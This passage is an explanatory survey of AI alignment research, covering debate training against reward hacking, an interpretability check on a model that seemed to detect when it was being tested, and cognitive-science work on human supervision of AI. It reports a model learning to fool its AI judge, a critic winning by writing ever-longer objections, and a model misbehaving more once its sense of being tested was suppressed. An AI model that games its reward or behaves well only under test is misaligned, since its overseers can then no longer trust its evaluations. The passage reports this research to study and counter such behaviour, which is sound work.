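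Debate still seems to be at the research stage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it at Google DeepMind to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed there. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, but most questions that need a judge have no such checker.

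In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Length thus swayed the AI judge as easily as it did Hackenburg and colleagues' human volunteers. Replacing people with AI judges may not be safe either, because Carro and colleagues found that debate made some models better judges but made no difference to others or made them worse.

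Anthropic used interpretability in its safety checks before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent the suspicion of being tested. When they suppressed some of this activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This was a lesion experiment with a practical purpose, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer in every other safety test than it is.

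Cognitive scientists still have few direct ways to influence how companies train their models. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues described their field's role in shaping leading AI systems as limited. They want more colleagues to join, which gives them a reason to say so, but their list of open questions supports their assessment. It includes what raters' choices measure, a question Irving and Askell had asked seven years earlier.

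Much of the current research happens at UK AISI, where Irving now works. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda covers whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss their choices or give them more time. It also covers how people who check the work of AI agents may stop paying attention when nearly everything they see is fine. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name limited attention as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The other four are biased judgement, disagreement about values, difficulty in imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

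Byrnes's programme has had the least visible effect on the laboratories. They choose rewards for language models mostly by trial and error, and nobody has yet described the brain's social instincts precisely enough for an engineer to build them.
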